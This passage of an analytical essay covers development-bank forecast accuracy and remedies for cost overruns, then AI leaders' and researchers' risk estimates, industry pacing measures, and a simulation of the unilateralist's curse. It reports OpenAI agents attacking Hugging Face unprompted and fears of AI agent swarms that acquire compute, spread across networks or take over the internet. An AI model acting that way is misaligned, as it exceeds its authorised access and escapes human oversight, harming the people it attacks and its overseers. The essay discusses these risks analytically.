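| World Bank roads | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Asian Development Bank roads | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Inter-American Development Bank roads | 25.5% | 23.8% |
| World Bank railways, ports and airports | 29.9% | 29.0% |
| Asian Development Bank railways, ports and airports | 21.4% | 20.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The banks' mistakes partly cancelled out. Costs ran about 11% over the estimates on average and construction finished about two years late, but traffic was slightly heavier than forecast. The World Bank's railways, ports and airports did worse than their averages suggest, since 64% of them fell short of the forecast. Those with published returns also had better ratings than the Bank's projects in general, so the full record is probably weaker.

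Even so, these projects did far better than Flyvbjerg's data would suggest. Parra López calculates that errors as large as those on Flyvbjerg's railways would have left 41% of the World Bank's non-road projects, and 60% of the Asian Development Bank's, with returns too low to justify their cost. The actual shares were about 8% and 16%.

Parra López attributes the banks' seemingly unbiased forecasts to the separation of roles. A borrowing country proposes and builds the project, while the bank appraises it and later publishes a second appraisal. In many countries, a single ministry promotes, pays for and evaluates its own projects. Parra López infers from this contrast that the bias found elsewhere comes mainly from strategic misrepresentation rather than from the way people think, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

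The inference has a gap, because separating the roles could remove wishful thinking as well as lying. Like Buehler's observers, a bank's appraisers may be less hopeful than a minister who sincerely believes in a new railway.

The World Bank's history also suggests that this arrangement doesn't deserve all the credit. The Bank was already lending to other governments and re-estimating returns in the 1970s, when its forecasts were much too high. Parra López cites an evaluation by the Bank's staff which found that the gap narrowed around 2000, for reasons that nobody fully understands.

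The later estimates may also be too high. A year after it opens, a road has delivered only a small part of its benefits, so the second calculation still relies on forecasts of future traffic. If the bank's staff are equally optimistic both times, the two figures will agree and both will be too high. Separate units within the banks review the reports and should catch careless or dishonest work, but they cannot observe traffic twenty years ahead either.

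### High forecasts fall and low ones rise

The banks may also have rejected too few projects for selection to matter much. Average forecast returns were between 20% and 36%, while the usual minimum was 12%, which Parra López assumes where a report gives none. If the minimum is one and a half standard deviations below the average forecast, about 93% of proposals pass. In the equal-variance example, the average error among them is then only 0.10, compared with 1.24 when a tenth pass. High forecasts among approved projects don't prove that the banks approved nearly everything, since proposals may have competed for limited funds.

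Parra López sorted individual road sections and other parts of projects by how far their forecast returns exceeded the minimum. World Bank road sections forecast to exceed it by two percentage points or less later showed returns 60% higher than forecast, on average, while those forecast to exceed it by 24 to 36 points showed returns 7% lower. For Asian Development Bank road sections, returns were 90% higher than forecast in the corresponding low group and about 45% lower in the high group. If appraisers were inflating forecasts for weak projects to get them approved, Parra López expected those that barely cleared the minimum to fall furthest short of their forecasts, but found no sign of this.

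Noise alone would produce this pattern. Suppose a bank's candidate roads return 25% on average, and half of the variance in the forecasts is error. A road with a forecast of 15% will return 20% on average, because low forecasts tend to be too low. A road with a forecast of 35% will return 30%. This effect could hide moderate inflation in the forecasts that narrowly passed, because it tends to make returns exceed those forecasts, while inflation makes them fall short.

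The banks' borderline road sections did better than forecast, which also suggests that the hurdle was probably below the average forecast for all candidates, so most would have passed. If forecasts are unbiased and errors follow a bell curve, projects beat their forecasts on average only when those forecasts are below the average for all candidates. When a board takes only the top tenth, even the borderline projects fall short of their forecasts on average. Pessimistic appraisers could also have produced the banks' result. If most candidates did pass, we would expect unbiased forecasts to be nearly right on average, as the banks' forecasts appear to have been.

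### When many projects come in under budget

Some critics of the planning fallacy point to projects that cost less than expected. *Does the Planning Fallacy Prevail in Social Infrastructure Projects?* (2022), by Love, Ika and Sing, covers about $6.5 billion of public construction in Hong Kong. The final cost was below the contract price for 43% of the projects. The researchers infer that the planning fallacy can explain at most the other 57%, and that optimism and pessimism coexist.

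Counting overruns cannot show how many estimates were biased. Suppose optimism makes every estimate 4% too low, and luck then moves the final cost up or down by a typical 22%, the same average and spread as for Sweden's go-ahead estimates. If the luck follows a bell curve, 43% of the projects will still finish under budget. With unbiased estimates, about half of the projects would overrun, so an overrun doesn't prove optimism.

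The Hong Kong figures are evidence against a large, universal bias at the contract stage. We can infer little from them about earlier estimates, because engineers have settled most of the design and bidders have submitted their prices by the time a contractor signs.

### Why adding the same percentage does not change the ranking

The simplest remedy for cost overruns is a uniform uplift, which adds the same percentage to every estimate of a given kind. This can correct the total budget, but the government may still build the wrong projects.

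Suppose two roads are each estimated to cost 100 million kronor, but the northern road will actually cost 160 million and the southern road 100 million. The northern road would bring benefits worth 300 million and the southern road 250 million, so the northern road ranks first on the estimates. If a ministry adds 30% to both estimates, their total rises to 260 million, which is what the two roads will cost together. But the northern road still appears to return 2.3 times its cost and the southern road 1.9 times. The true figures are 1.9 and 2.5, so the ministry should build the southern road first.

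The ranking stays the same because the uplift divides every ratio of benefits to costs by the same number. It can change if the ministry ranks projects by benefits minus costs, since an uplift subtracts more from expensive projects, or if it applies different uplifts to roads and railways. Eliasson regards the distorted choice of projects as worse than the overruns. The International Transport Forum's *Tackling systematic cost overruns in infrastructure projects* (2015) is more reassuring, pointing out that a systematic bias need not distort the choice of projects, since the ranking is already correct if, for example, every cost is 30% too low.

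An uplift can still change how many projects pass. If a ministry builds anything whose estimated benefits exceed its estimated costs, adding 40% to every cost means that benefits must exceed 1.4 times the original cost estimate. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, describes what such a correction would have done to 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank helped to finance. It would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, and would not have improved the overall economic results.

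Parra López gives a similar example from the Inter-American Development Bank's roads. Raising the minimum forecast return from 12% to 15% would have excluded several worthwhile road sections and none of the bad ones, because the bad ones had higher forecasts.

### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ most when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose the true values of a large batch of proposals average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Half are familiar projects, such as ordinary roads, whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are unfamiliar, such as tunnels through unexplored rock, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. All the estimates are unbiased, and the errors follow bell curves.

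If the board approves the tenth of projects with the highest estimates, 86% of those it approves will be tunnels, although the tunnels are no better than the roads. The table shows the effect of each remedy.

| What the board does | Average estimate | Average true value | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the top tenth at face value | 3.21 | 0.86 | 2.35 |
| Deducts 2.35 from every estimate, then takes the top tenth | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
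| Raises the hurdle so that only a twentieth pass | 3.94 | 0.88 | 3.07 |
| Shrinks each estimate according to its noise, then takes the top tenth | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Checks the tunnels until they are as predictable as the roads, then takes the top tenth | 1.96 | 1.57 | 0.39 |

The uniform deduction, which works like an uplift, removes the disappointment without improving the projects. The higher hurdle is worse because it halves the number of projects and barely improves their quality. It also increases the average disappointment, because an even greater share of the approved projects are tunnels with lucky estimates. Shrinkage removes the disappointment and also helps the board select better projects, since it keeps 80% of a road's estimate but only 20% of a tunnel's. Better information leads to the best selection, though some disappointment remains unless the board shrinks those estimates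 too.

A board can use past projects to decide how far to shrink its estimates. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a method by Bordley that uses the record of similar projects as a prior and combines it with a forecast of the new project. In simulated decisions, the combined forecast had smaller errors than either the record or the project forecast alone. Other researchers give more weight to the past projects that most resemble the new one.

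Eliasson's preferred remedy is to keep more projects in planning than the government can afford and cancel the worst as better estimates arrive. A published list of projects just outside the plan would show politicians what they could build with the money saved by cancelling a poor project in the plan. Eliasson argues that it matters little whether the early estimates were too low because of optimism, lying or selection, since cancellation would help in each case.

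Cancelling projects could, however, make Sweden's go-ahead estimates look worse. They are nearly right on average, partly because they have so little effect on which projects are built. If the government started cancelling projects with high go-ahead estimates, a larger share of the remaining projects would have estimates that were too low by chance. Overruns after the go-ahead would rise, even though the government would be building better projects.

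### Outside review in Norway

Norway has outside reviewers check the estimates for large public projects before the government approves a budget. According to Andalib and Mills, estimators divide a project into 8 to 12 cost categories and give each low, most likely and high figures. They then break down whichever category adds most to the uncertainty, and repeat this until they have 30 or 40 factors. Norwegian infrastructure projects have since come in slightly under budget on average. Eliasson cites research by Odeck, Welde and Volden that found outside review greatly reduced overruns on Norwegian roads.

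This procedure acts on several causes at once. With low and high figures, estimators can work out an average cost instead of relying on the most likely one. The reviewers have nothing to gain from a low estimate, so they can correct both sincere optimism and deliberate understatement. Careful review also reduces noise, which weakens selection. The procedure's success is a good reason to copy it, but does not show which of these problems Norway had.

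Review before the budget also comes too late to stop a project from growing during early planning. A reviewer can accurately estimate the cost of two ski jumps and an arena without asking why the town chose to build them instead of repairing the old jump.

### Reference class forecasting in Britain

Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster collects similar completed projects, works out how far each one overran its budget, and adds enough to the new estimate to give a chosen chance of staying within budget. For railways, Flyvbjerg's data imply adding 40% to the estimate for an even chance and 68% for a 90% chance. The British government made the method compulsory for its large projects in 2003.

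*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. They cost 5% more than budgeted on average, whereas a 2002 review of 50 large public projects had found an average overrun of 38%. The budgeting method used for these 39 projects was supposed to give each one an even chance of staying within budget, and 62% did.

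Much of this improvement could come simply from larger budgets. If a project used to cost 38% more than its budget, and officials make the budget 31% larger, the same project will now overrun by only 5%, even if nobody forecasts better or builds more cheaply. Individual projects were still hard to predict. Their costs ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40%. Even after the correction, a few large overruns pulled the average up to 5% over budget, while the median project came in 5% under. A ministry that gives each project an even chance of staying within budget will therefore tend to overspend on its projects as a whole.

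The comparison is rough. The earlier review covered public projects in general, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads. Park used the older figures because the government had not kept the records of individual projects. Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones that did not use the method. The American budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. Their average overrun was still far below Britain's earlier figure, at 8% compared with 38%. Park has no earlier American figure, so we cannot tell whether Britain improved more than it would have without the method.

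Results elsewhere are mixed. Cantarelli and colleagues find the evidence generally favourable, including a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey where the method improved cost forecasts. But it did not help a large Danish public project, and a study in Iceland found little reason to adopt it because road forecasts there were already accurate. Many of the favourable studies cover a single project or a narrow group.

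Cantarelli and colleagues also describe practical problems. A reference class that is too broad mixes projects that have little in common, and one that is too narrow contains too few to be reliable. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so planners of one have to use other complex projects as the reference class. Managers may also spend a larger budget simply because they have it. The International Transport Forum reports that Britain itself came to question uplifts for encouraging higher spending.

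Sponsors can also cancel an uplift by submitting lower estimates, just as they can pad forecasts they expect a board to cut. When their projects are complete, the larger overruns enter the record and justify a larger uplift.

### Why a successful correction does not reveal the cause

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the method would work against lying. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main reason for bad estimates. Kahneman told Park that because the method relies on past results instead of anyone's judgement, it could correct deception as well as honest optimism, provided independent agencies did the checking. Park concludes that the British results support Kahneman, and that optimism and misrepresentation are the best explanations for overruns.

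But the past errors of completed projects reflect selection as well as any bias, so an uplift based on those errors corrects for both. In world A, the board picks the top tenth of unbiased estimates, while in world B, the forecasters are optimists and the board chooses by lottery. In both worlds, an auditor finds an average error of 1.24 in past projects and deducts that amount from every new estimate. If the boards keep choosing the same way, the corrected estimates for approved projects will be right on average in both worlds.

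The difference appears only among the rejected projects. Their corrected estimates are also right in world B, but are now 1.38 too low in world A.

Past errors can also have causes other than bias or selection among projects. The International Transport Forum notes that planners often base new estimates on prices from old contracts. Builders may bid low to win a contract and make their profit from extra work afterwards, so those prices understate what the client finally paid. An uplift would also correct for this, as long as builders kept behaving the same way.

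A failed correction is no easier to interpret. It would fail if sponsors lowered their estimates in response, which would suggest deception. But it would also fail in world A, without anyone lying, if the board applied its old hurdle of 1.81 to the corrected estimates. Only about 1.5% of projects would then pass, and their estimates would still be 0.54 too high.

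## How worried are the people who build advanced AI?

If AI developers worry less about the dangers than other people do, selection and optimism could both explain why they go ahead. But several leaders of AI companies have publicly given estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that are not low, though people often assume that developers are less worried.

### What the leaders say

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2025 an interviewer asked him for his "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity or causes a similar disaster. Amodei disliked the term but, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

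Amodei has since become more worried about the near future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, he wrote that pausing AI development had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He changed his mind about the pace because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

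In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small". This need not contradict the 25% forecast, which has to allow for companies and governments making bad choices, while "very small" assumes they make good ones. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, refuses to estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In July 2026 he told a reporter that the odds were "very low" but would not give even a range (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). When an interviewer asked him in September about a 10% chance of extinction, he said that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, and that he considered a risk of that size by the end of the decade unacceptable (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI's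 Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026). In October he said that the world would have to accept some "bad things" from AI, but not "catastrophic risks" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*, 2026).

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, has given figures between 10% and 20% for the chance of doom from AI (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after many years at Meta, is much less worried. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

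Neither Shontell nor Scribner lists a figure for the current heads of Google DeepMind, Meta or any Chinese laboratory. Leaders who think the danger is negligible have little reason to publish a probability, so the published figures may come mostly from the more worried ones. But very worried leaders may also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors.

### What their employees say

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right. He added that the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher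 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, attributes that estimate to Anthropic's alignment lead and places the risk within this decade.

That forecast is more frightening than Amodei's 25%, although the number is smaller. Amodei's figure has no deadline and includes futures that go very badly without killing everyone. Even so, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

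People at OpenAI have given similar warnings. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

Coxon's posts, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), also claim that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language in the press. If so, their public risk estimates are too low. Some observers suspected that public warnings were exaggerated instead. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing", since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful. Axios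 found this unconvincing because prominent researchers had given similar estimates for years. People who resign also have little reason to promote their former employer.

### Compared with whom?

Surveys of experts give lower figures than these leaders do, at least for the worst outcomes. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), was 5%. But between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

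In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues describe a 2022 tournament that compared the forecasts of AI specialists with those of "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

A newer survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland covered a wider range of harms. In it, 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. The estimates, reproduced by Scribner, ranged from 12.8% for harm from false information to 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities.

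| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Musk | 10–20% | "Doom" | None |
| Hubinger, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | End of the decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |
| 272 experts | 21.5% | Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similar loss of power | None |
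| AI specialists, 2022 (median) | 3% | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 |

The rows are hard to compare because some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control of society. The two older studies predate the advances and incidents of 2026, and their participants may have changed their minds since, as Amodei did. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since, calls all such numbers gut feelings.

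Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues asked 22 people the same question about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all specialists, put it at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They then spent weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement, but neither group moved far towards the other.

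On these figures, the leaders who give numbers are more worried than the typical AI researcher was in 2023, and far more worried than the superforecasters. They seem less worried only when compared with the most alarmed outsiders. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher, puts p(doom) at 99.99%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

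Comparing developers with their critics exaggerates the difference in worry, because people tend to become critics when they are worried. Surveys of researchers have another weakness, since most respondents were never in a position to start a frontier laboratory. The best comparison would be with people who had the skill and money to build advanced AI and decided not to, but nobody keeps a list of them.

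### Who joins and who leaves

Worry about AI can be a reason to join a company that builds it. Amodei writes that the lack of easy answers about AI's risks made him ask whether to work in the field at all. He later founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could reduce the danger from the whole industry. Amodei says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has since recruited came because of some responsible practice it was known for. Someone who had never thought about the dangers would have had less reason to choose Anthropic over a rival.

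Such recruits still differ from the worried people who stay away. Two people may both put the risk at 20%, but the one who thinks careful engineers can reduce it has a reason to apply, while the one who thinks no company can reduce it does not. A survey of probability estimates alone would miss this difference.

Many people who remain in the AI industry are worried about it, even though resignations ought to leave the calmer employees behind. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and kept working at Anthropic. Other colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation.

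Working at an AI lab might also change what people believe. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) recalls that in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By July 2026 he was calling the odds of extinction "very low". This is what we would expect if running an AI company made people more hopeful, but the 2015 remark sounds partly like a joke. Amodei moved the other way. After twelve years in AI, and with a large stake in Anthropic, he was calling for the industry to slow down.

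Money could influence these beliefs too. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up stock options by leaving shortly before Anthropic's expected public offering. But we can't infer much from one person's decision about how the prospect of wealth affects everyone else. A researcher could learn more by recording people's risk estimates before they accept a job and again after their shares have become valuable.

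### Reasons to go ahead anyway

Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes executives who call AI potentially catastrophic while racing to make it more powerful. They give several reasons for racing that do not depend on the risk being low.

One reason to continue is that somebody else would build it anyway. Amodei argues that holding his company back might simply leave AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. Officials in Washington reason the same way. Axios quotes one in the Trump administration as saying America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

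Developers also hope to influence their rivals. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. He believes this works best for the company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

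A calculation shows why a worried person might accept these arguments. Suppose the founders of a company believe that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if they stay out, because others will build AI regardless, and 18% if they take part and raise the industry's standards. If they want to prevent a catastrophe, they should take part. But if their entry would speed up the race and raise the chance to 22%, they should stay out. The founders can therefore be pessimistic about AI and still choose wrongly because they overestimate their own good influence. Amodei's evidence for that influence is mostly his own experience, and he is not a neutral judge of it.

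People who build AI may also accept a risk they consider high because they expect large benefits, and more people would die if those benefits were delayed. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Altman's public position is less compatible with this kind of bargain. He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop. To continue, he must believe that the risk is very low or that OpenAI can make it very low before the danger arrives. Amodei's position also depends partly on such a belief, because he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

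The AI Futures Project, an outside forecasting group that publishes scenarios of AI development, disputes that belief. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group expects an international agreement would be necessary. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate with China, then resuming slowly only if the talks fail. The group shares Amodei's fear of losing to an authoritarian state, but would test whether China will cooperate before assuming it won't.

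### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had already disagreed. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Altman wrote that development should be slower than it could be, but that pacing did not mean stopping.

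Some companies have also delayed their own work. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic announced in November that it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help improve later ones. That wait could grow longer over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026).

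A delay is better evidence of worry than a speech, because a company that delays can lose its lead. But these delays are short. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that models will reach a dangerous level after six more generations, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only twelve weeks.

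Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would also bind his rivals. Supporting such a rule puts a company at less of a competitive disadvantage than waiting alone would, so its support is weaker evidence of worry than a long voluntary delay. Investors do not seem to have expected the voluntary measures to hurt Anthropic much, because its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them.

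## What does each explanation imply about the developers who go ahead?

Suppose that five companies could each build a certain AI system, and that building it is the harmful step in the unilateralist's curse. As before, the true value of building it is −1, each company's estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, and a company goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. To represent optimism bias, we add a shared lean, which raises all five estimates by the same amount.

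The table shows the chance that the harmful system goes ahead under different ways of deciding.

| Shared lean | One company decides alone | Any of the five can build it | The five take a majority vote | The five act on their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 58% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | 17% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 69% | Nearly 100% | 83% | 87% |

Averaging the five companies' estimates cancels most of the random error but none of their shared optimism bias, so pooling leads to worse decisions when the bias is larger than the harm. Suppose the true value is −1. With a bias of 0.5, a typical company estimates −0.5, and pooling usually gives the right answer. With a bias of 1.5, a typical company estimates +0.5, and pooling makes the five more likely to agree to go ahead, which is a mistake. One company deciding alone would do better, because a pessimistic random error would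 sometimes stop it.

### If the errors are only noise

In the first row, the system can go ahead without anyone being reckless, greedy or incompetent. Companies that build it estimate its value at +0.53 on average, while companies that hold back estimate it at −1.29, which is slightly too pessimistic. The two groups differ only in luck, so an investigator who compared the founders' honesty or the engineers' skill would find no difference.

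Replacing the most hopeful person leaves much of the risk in place. Suppose the keenest company is about to build a harmful system, but a government replaces its head and the successor makes a fresh estimate. The chance that somebody builds the system is still 42%, because another company may already have wanted to or the successor may reach the same conclusion. When the next harmful system becomes possible and everyone makes new estimation errors, the chance is 58% again. Having only two companies would lower that 58% to 29%.

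The same sorting can happen inside a company. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical project with a 10% chance of destroying the world. Applicants' estimates of the risk vary at random, and the company hires only those who think it is low enough to accept. Every employee then sincerely believes the risk is acceptable, and is mistaken. An OpenAI employee commented that selective hiring was "very real", since many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave because of the stress. This was one person's impression, and some very worried people do stay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios.

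Pooling works in the first row only because the companies that hold back take part. Suppose 30 groups of founders consider building the system, and each starts a company if its estimate is above zero. About five will. If those five then vote, they will all favour going ahead, because every group with a negative estimate stayed out of the industry. Bostrom and colleagues noticed that some people cannot take a step only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means, so a vote among those who can take it favours going ahead. A survey of existing AI companies has the same weakness, and its results could suggest a shared bias even if nobody was biased before the industry formed.

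Biologists have pooled their judgement before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. Even a crude rule would help if everyone obeyed it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the expected loss, because only one person could then make the mistake instead of five.

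Institutions often protect against the unilateralist's curse without anyone thinking about it. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. But Armstrong thinks this protection is weakest for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI falls into all three categories. When critics challenged researchers who were making flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which were methods designed for ordinary research risks.

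Others object that deferring to the group would have prevented a lot of progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom's team conceded that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of independent action better than its failures, and that past societies may have discouraged it too much for other reasons. The objection is also weaker for irreversible steps.

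### If every developer is too hopeful

With a lean of 1.5, even the companies that hold back underestimate the system's harm, putting its value at −0.64 on average. If real developers are like this, an executive who gives a 25% chance of disaster may be sincere, worried and still too optimistic. With a lean of 0.5, the companies that hold back are about right, because their pessimistic errors offset the lean.

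Having fewer developers also helps less when there is a lean. Suppose a government merges the five companies into one national project to end the race between them. Without a lean, the chance of the harmful system falls from 58% to 16%. With a lean of 1.5, it falls from nearly 100% to 69%.

Outside estimates become more valuable as the companies' lean grows. Suppose five outsiders have no lean but know less than the companies, so their errors are twice as large. If they decide by averaging their estimates, they approve the harmful system 13% of the time. The companies' average approves it 1% of the time with no lean, 13% with a lean of 0.5, and 87% with a lean of 1.5. A government therefore needs a rough estimate of the lean before deciding whether to rely on the companies or the outsiders.

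*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI developers have a large optimism bias. It compares AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge, ignores engineers' warnings about the site, and puts the chance of any trouble at 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the planning fallacy and attachment to an exciting idea. They also think that AI researchers have grown used to risks no other engineers would accept. They say anaesthetists similarly grew used to high death rates, which stayed about a hundred times higher than today's for more than two decades, partly because they looked good by the standards of surgery.

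In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares make a selection argument. They say they warned many of the future founders, and that people who really understood the danger did not start AI companies. This argument assumes they are right about the danger. It also differs from selection on noise, because a hopeful temperament lasts from one decision to the next. If temperament separates founders from everyone else, replacing them with people chosen at random would help with later decisions too.

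The evidence for the planning fallacy is strongest for people's forecasts of their own work, so developers' safety plans are more likely to show it than their estimates of the risk of human extinction. A company may be realistic about the dangers of an uncontrolled system and still expect its own researchers to learn how to control it sooner than they will. Reference class forecasting would normally correct such a plan by comparing it with similar completed projects, but nobody has a record of completed projects to control superintelligence.

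### If the estimates are not the reason

A developer can also build a harmful system without misjudging it. Suppose each company estimates the system's value without bias but also expects a private gain worth 1.5 from building it. The company builds when its estimate plus 1.5 is above zero, which gives the same chances as the table's last row. Better estimates would not stop these companies, because a typical one already knows that the system is harmful. Stopping them would take a law, a fine or some other deterrent that outweighs the gain.

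The blog post about responsible employees describes the extreme case of a company that cares only about money. Such a company would treat bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad, since it would earn nothing after either, so it might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid losing a fifth of its market share. Competition does not reliably remove such companies. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that Volkswagen and Boeing are still giants after an emissions fraud and two fatal crashes.

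Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suspects that AI companies use their warnings to hide ordinary commercial motives. He told followers in September 2026 that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits. Lobbying against an audit is better evidence about a company's incentives than about its beliefs, because both an optimist and a cynic would want to avoid the expense.

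Some developers may want different things from the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, asking whether it would be "so bad" if AIs replaced us. Qureshi, introducing the writer Jasmine Sun's interviews with AI researchers, lists as motives optimism for humanity, a belief that the technology is inevitable, and a wish to secure one's own future. A few interviewees hoped that machines would end up in charge. Correcting the risk estimates of people with such goals might not change their decision to go ahead.

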